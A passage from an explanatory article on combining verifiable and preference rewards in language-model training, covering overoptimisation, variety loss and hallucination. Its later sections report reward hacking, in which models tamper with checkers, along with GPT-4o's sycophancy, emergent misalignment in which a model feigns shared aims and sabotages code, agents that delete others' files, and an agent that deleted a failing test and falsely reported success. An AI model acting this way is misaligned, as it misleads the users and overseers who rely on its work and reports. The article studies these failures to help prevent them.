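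With GPT-5.5 as the final judge, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on the Gemini verdict alone did. But the model trained on the verdict alone wrote in a narrow style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution across 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing.

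A KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model was a poor substitute for VARL. Even the strongest penalty left the stories less human-like than VARL's, and it limited the gain in win rate. The penalty compares token probabilities, so it doesn't directly measure properties of the whole story, such as an ominous tone.

When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, which fluctuated widely in the policy's stories during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it short descriptions of plot, characters and style instead. "Human-like" here means similar to human stories in those respects, and a reader might still be able to tell the difference.

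#### Arithmetic with a flawed verifier

In the third task, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could edit the file that checked its answer. VARL raised the true success rate from 20% to 60%, while training on the flawed check alone taught the model to edit the file. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so this result shows that good examples help but is not evidence about human ones.

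This task also compared multiplying the two rewards with adding them. A solution that tampered with the file still earned the verifier's point under addition after the discriminator had learned to recognise it, whereas its reward fell toward zero under multiplication. In bug fixing, the two methods worked about equally well because the rewards conflicted less.

### Length

The right length for a response depends on the request, but both kinds of reward can make responses longer. Reward models often give long replies higher scores, as in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment. Verifiable rewards can also lengthen reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that longer solutions are right more often on average because they work in smaller steps. If so, GRPO makes long solutions more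 likely even though the reward doesn't include length, which would explain why R1-Zero's responses grew during training. On easy problems, the extra length only adds text. A separate length reward reverses the growth, though GDPO's mathematics experiments showed that it can reduce accuracy.

### Variety

Reduced variety was a known side effect of RLHF before verifiable rewards became common, and the usual reference is work by Kirk and colleagues from 2023. In tasks with checkable answers, the loss also has a practical cost, because a model that always tries the same approach gains little from a second attempt. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

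$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of eight problems half the time and each of two harder ones 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 41%, and its pass@64 is above 99%. Training then raises the success rate on the eight easier problems to 80% but lowers it to zero on the two harder ones. Pass@1 rises to 64%, while pass@64 falls to 80%. This training helps a user who asks once but hurts a developer who can run 64 attempts and test them all.

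In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth and the last pass, the share of problems on two hard benchmarks that the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

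Chen and colleagues attribute this to most updates going to problems the model could already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, $p$ is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO cannot learn from these problems because it gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all of them fail, so the training has to penalise wrong answers even when there is no right one to compare them with.

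A preference reward alone is unlikely to restore variety, because it trains the policy toward whichever style the reward model scores highest, as the ominous stories illustrate. VARL's discriminator did better because its score for a style drops as the policy overuses that style.

### New ability or more frequent success

The same measure is central to a dispute over what verifiable rewards do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a few attempts, but the base models solved more as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of harder science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and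 colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could add new ways of reasoning.

A model with 128 attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass all its tests.

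Wen and colleagues replied that guessing does matter on harder problems. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and they used an 8-billion-parameter language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still outperformed its untrained version on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

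They also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though it checks only answers. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $p_c = 0.2$, sound attempts average 0.97 and flawed ones −0.24. An individual flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets about 1.18, so training reinforces some bad reasoning too. In the experiments, many correct answers to easy training problems still had flawed reasoning late in training.

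The theorem shows that sound reasoning becomes more frequent, which Yue and colleagues accept, so it doesn't refute them. The AIME results are stronger evidence against their position, but they depend on a fallible judge of reasoning, and each competition has only 30 problems.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, question the measurements behind many claims of progress. Some comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the untrained one, so part of the measured gain comes from the extra attempts. Tu and colleagues reran published models with the same number of attempts, prompts and checker. Open-RS3, a small model with a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, scored 30.9% in their test. Other scores rose, including one model's score on AMC23, which went from 79.3% to 85.7%. Random seeds and sampling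 settings alone can shift an AIME score by three to five points. These corrections weaken many reported gains but don't show which side of the dispute is right.

#### What the 2026 experiments add

An environment may change the answer, because a model can use what it learns in one step to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two separate facts, while others needed the first fact to search for the second. The table shows how many of the 100 questions of each type a model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

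| Problem type | Untrained | Trained | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search and no training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues read this as evidence that training with tools adds ability, but the numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or better would occur about one time in nine. Across both search types, the split was ten gains to two losses, which is suggestive because a split that good or better would occur only about 2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems lowered the figure in the last row from 77 to 73, so exposure to the data probably doesn't explain the gain.

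Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a larger effect in mathematics by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions, and then trained it with GRPO. Averaged over five models, ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. That gain can't be credited to the reward alone, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found. The result fits Yue and colleagues' observation about distillation.

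Chen and colleagues also found that during ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times before training, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Some of these changes may be luck, though, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

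Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" solution. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some probability, so training can always be described as making an existing solution more frequent. A more useful test is whether training lets a developer obtain solutions that were previously too rare to find. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that this depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training. It reports that some long runs showed steady gains on difficult programming tasks and none on others. In short runs on mathematics, most of the improvement comes from the model succeeding more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. The experiments on both sides used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about longer training of much larger models.

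### Factual reliability and admitting ignorance

A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else never rewards "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this effect on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, then asked them questions that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Every model declined less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

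The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward the model for declining to answer them. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: answerable only | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: answerable only | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
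| Declined, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Correct, GSM8K | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Correct, AMC23 | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The habit of declining spread from mathematics to factual questions that training had not covered. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The lower mathematics scores suggest that the models became somewhat too cautious. The right proportion of unanswerable problems in training also varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but declined most of the unanswerable ones when the share was 30%. At 50%, the larger Llama model lost a good deal of accuracy. Another remedy would be to give wrong answers a lower reward than declining, as Cursor does with rejected code suggestions.

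Fine-tuning a model on another model's solutions can remove nearly all its caution, as reinforcement learning can. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model skipped 1,136, a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions skipped 102, and a version trained with reinforcement learning skipped 103. Both versions were slightly less accurate than the original on questions that all the models attempted. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.60 to 0.69 in the fine-tuned version and 0.68 in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

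The larger DeepSeek models gave a better result. DeepSeek-R1 skipped 81 questions, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on the shared questions (34.6% against 27.5%) and had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy (0.32 against 0.50). R1's training combined verifiable rewards, preference rewards and fine-tuning, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

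Preference rewards risk favoring pleasant but false statements, because readers can't always tell that they are false. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, training on a preference model alone lowered factual accuracy. The experiment did not test whether the model would admit when it didn't know something. A combined reward probably needs to encourage such admissions explicitly, because a model can pass tests and please readers without making them.

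### How evaluations can mislead

Many of the preference figures come from language models acting as judges, which can favour longer answers. Bao and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to compare explanations of exam questions. It picked a wordy fine-tuned model's explanations over a more concise model's 69% of the time, although a classifier had scored the concise ones as better support for the correct answer. It also picked its own longer explanations over those of their trained Qwen model 95% of the time. Bao and colleagues attribute both results to length. The second result is weak evidence for this, because the judge may favour its own style or its explanations may have been better. No people judged the explanations, so these results don't show which ones students would find useful.

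Judges are also unstable. Tu and colleagues report that changing the random seed or the order of the two answers can shift results by as much as the claimed improvements. They recommend scoring the same outputs with several versions of the judge's prompt and publishing the spread of scores.

A benchmark can also resemble the training check too closely. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the exact phrase "I don't know" in its answer box, the same phrase that training rewarded. A model that explained why a problem had no solution but left out the phrase counted as failing to decline. Similarly, models trained to follow instructions can learn the particular constraints in their training, such as word limits, and do worse on new ones. Tu and colleagues cite a test with 58 unfamiliar constraints in which models showed this weakness, though training with verifiable rewards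 helped.

In some cases, the model may have seen the benchmark. Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025, which came out after the model. AIME problems are harder, which could explain part of the drop, but it is hard to explain how the model answered more than half of the incomplete MATH-500 problems unless it had memorized some of them. Chen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both used this model, so gains in their experiments on older mathematics benchmarks may partly reflect better recall.

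Averages can hide losses even when every individual score is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examined a training method that helps a model keep solving problems the untrained model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems, but its higher average score did not show this. The evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks, but researchers can easily report the number of problems that only the untrained model solved alongside the average. In Zhai and colleagues' mathematics results, both models solved 84 problems, and only the separate counts show that three of those problems were different.

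## How models exploit the combined reward

A policy trained on test results and preference scores can raise both without writing better code. The tests may have gaps, and the reward model may give higher scores for features that readers don't care about. The policy can learn to exploit these weaknesses even if nobody intends it, because training makes any output that scores above its group's average more likely, regardless of why it scored well.

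### Why a second reward helps

Each reward can catch failures that the other misses. Tests reject a broken repair of the median function even if its explanation is appealing, and a preference score marks down a working repair that is unreadable. If weak tests accept 10% of broken repairs and the reward model gives high scores to 10% of broken repairs, only 1% do well on both, provided the errors are unrelated.

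Even at a rate of 1%, a policy that writes 10,000 broken repairs during training will produce about 100 that score well on both rewards, and the updates make repairs like them more common. The two rewards' errors may also share a cause. A rater who sees "8 passed" has good reason to believe the function works, so a gap in the tests raises the preference score as well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that shows how much depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose a score is the true quality $X$ plus unrelated noise $Z$, both normally distributed. An answer that scores $s$ above average is then better than average by only

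$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 above average is really only 1 better. Averaging two such scores with unrelated noise halves the noise variance, and the same lead of 2 is then worth 1.33. If the two scores' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is worth only 1.05, so the second score adds almost nothing.

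Adding the rewards also lets the policy neglect the harder one and collect more of the easier one. Multiplying them, as VARL does, prevents this, but outputs that undeservedly score high on both rewards still get a high combined reward.

### Overoptimisation of a learned reward

In the noise formula, a higher score always means higher quality on average, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. With real reward models, quality can start to fall while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully.

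Measuring it with people would have taken a great many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

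$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$, which is not the KL coefficient here, sets how fast they wear off. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero, the starting policy's score, at $e$ times that distance. Training therefore loses all its gains when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The smaller model's score climbs throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the decline.

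Picking the best of $n$ answers, as WebGPT did, gave a similar curve with $\beta d$ in place of $\beta \log d$. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which it peaked or the gap between the two scores.

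Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any the labelers saw. Human labelers also sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and the experiment leaves out this source of error. Training on real people's choices could therefore go wrong in ways these curves don't show.

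Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation with a reward model also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length changed the results but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

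#### How far the data allow training to go

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they show that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the achievable gain, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the gain by only about 41%.

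The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The judge was again a model, and the policies came from best-of-$n$ selection and a related method instead of reinforcement learning. The result is therefore better evidence for how the limit grows than for its value in a particular PPO or GRPO run.

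### The combined reward over a longer run

These experiments optimised a learned score alone. Pronesti and colleagues tested training with both a learned score and a verifier. They trained on the MATH problems for three times as long as usual, once with G3PO, which ranks answers by correctness first, and once with GRPO on the plain sum of the two rewards.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Learned score | Tokens per answer |
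|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum of rewards | Three times | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

When the rewards were summed, the learned score rose by 40% and answers became 2.4 times as long, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points, even though the verifier checked every answer. Strict priority reduced the loss of accuracy to half a point but did not stop the exploitation. The learned score still rose, and answers became 1.9 times as long.

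Groups in which every answer is correct help explain why. The verifier gives all of these answers the same reward, so under either method their advantages depend only on the learned score. With eight answers per problem and an accuracy of 76%, at least 11% of groups would be entirely correct, and more if some problems are easier than others. In those groups, the policy loses no verifier reward by writing longer answers that get a higher learned score.

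Pronesti and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of accuracy to the rule that a wrong answer can never outrank a correct one. This explanation is doubtful because the plain sum ranks answers in almost the same order if the learned score lies between 0 and 1, as it appears to. G3PO also uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences, so a policy gains nothing extra by widening the margin between answers. This may matter more than the rule about wrong answers. With only one seed, the difference between losing 1.6 points and losing 0.5 could be partly chance. The test also doesn't show how a reward for tone or clarity would behave.

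### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of a combined reward in a released product involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

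According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

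Adding a reward can weaken the others even if nobody lowers their weights. Under GRPO, a single reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. If a developer adds a second reward that is unrelated to the first but varies equally, the first reward's correlation with the advantage drops to 0.71. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or its algorithm, so this calculation only illustrates how this can happen.

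OpenAI's checks before release also relied on users' approval. In a trial with a small share of users, the new model did well on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the trial could not expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch.

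This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. Still, the account is consistent with Meta researchers' finding that a larger weight on heart reactions lowered the helpfulness score.

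### Cheating on the environment reward

A model can exploit an environment reward by satisfying a check without doing the task, for example by interfering with the check or by finding an answer it was supposed to work out. Learning to do this may also lead the model to misbehave outside the task. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, including cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and attempting to sabotage code.

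Anthropic then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in evaluations that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A preference reward may therefore correct behaviour only in situations like those in its training prompts. This is a particular risk when training uses preference rewards for chat and tests for everything else.

Anthropic found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, making the RLHF prompts more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to other kinds of misbehaviour, apparently because the model doesn't learn to associate it with wrongdoing. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment shows what can follow from cheating,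 not how often ordinary training leads to it. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), a separate Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

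Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". This matters in environments that keep earlier attempts in the context, because a low reward makes a cheat less likely only after the next update. Until then, the model can copy the cheat from the failed attempt.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. The benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives eight of the results, including the ones InternetUA reported for Grok and the Claude models.

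| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

"Cheating" here covers more than gaming a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. The agent reached its goal by crossing a boundary, not by exploiting a faulty test.

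The rates don't show what caused the differences. The models differ in size, data, rewards and safety training, and their developers have not published enough to separate these influences. Even among Google's three models, the rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A low rate could reflect better tests in training, more varied RLHF or a model that recognises when it is being evaluated.

The type of task matters too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

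*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found lower rates of severe cases in real use. In about 2% of the 8,600 coding agent sessions it examined, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and a similar share involved serious attempts to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests were converted. In training, the deletion could have raised the test reward and the false report could have raised the preference score, so neither reward would have offset the error in the other. However, the study observed agents that were already trained, and it doesn't show that training on either reward caused this behavior.

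### Remedies

The best-supported remedy for a flawed environment reward is to fix the checker. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a single exploitable flaw in the checker left the model with almost no correct answers. In Anthropic's study, preventing the cheating also stopped the wider misbehaviour. But flaws can be hard to find. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, urges evaluators to use automated tools to search agents' transcripts for cheating. It used human review to confirm the cases its own tool flagged, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable alternative, because few of the models tested in Britain admitted to it.

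Another approach is to plant known shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with programming tasks. Developers can use such tasks to compare training methods without relying on a human or a language model to spot cheating. However, the program detects only the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

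There are strong reasons to use held-out tests, but less direct evidence that they prevent cheating. RLEF used them, but its experiments varied the feedback, so they don't show how much cheating the tests prevented. Held-out tests also fail if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. NIST calls this solution contamination and defines it as solving a task with information that the agent wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in a realistic setting.

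#### Stopping early and penalising distance

Good evidence supports stopping early when the reward is learned. Gao and colleagues' curves have a clear peak, and both of Pronesti and colleagues' methods were more accurate at the usual length than at three times that length. DeepSeek kept its training on preference rewards short for this reason. Stopping early requires a precise measure of quality that training does not optimise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500, so a small test can easily miss the peak.

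Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than early stopping. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy, that score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty is a weak defence against cheating on a test, because it doesn't depend on whether a solution is honest. Suppose the reference model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard task and fails in the rest. With a reward of 1 for passing and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy has odds of cheating $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times those of the reference model, so it cheats 99.6% of the time. Raising the coefficient to 0.5 limits cheating to about 7%, but it would also limit an honest solution that started at 1% to about 7%.

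#### Several reward models and fresh labels

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Training can use the average score, or it can use the lowest, which is called pessimistic scoring and requires an answer to score well on every model. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, as in the example where a correlation of 0.8 removed most of the value of a second score. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes, such as scoring long answers too highly, and an ensemble takes more compute to run.

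Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause more directly, because people then judge the answers that the current policy writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each round follows the same curve, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Nvidia trained its chat teacher in a similar way. For an environment reward, the equivalent is to read what the policy wrote, add tests for any cheats found, and train again.
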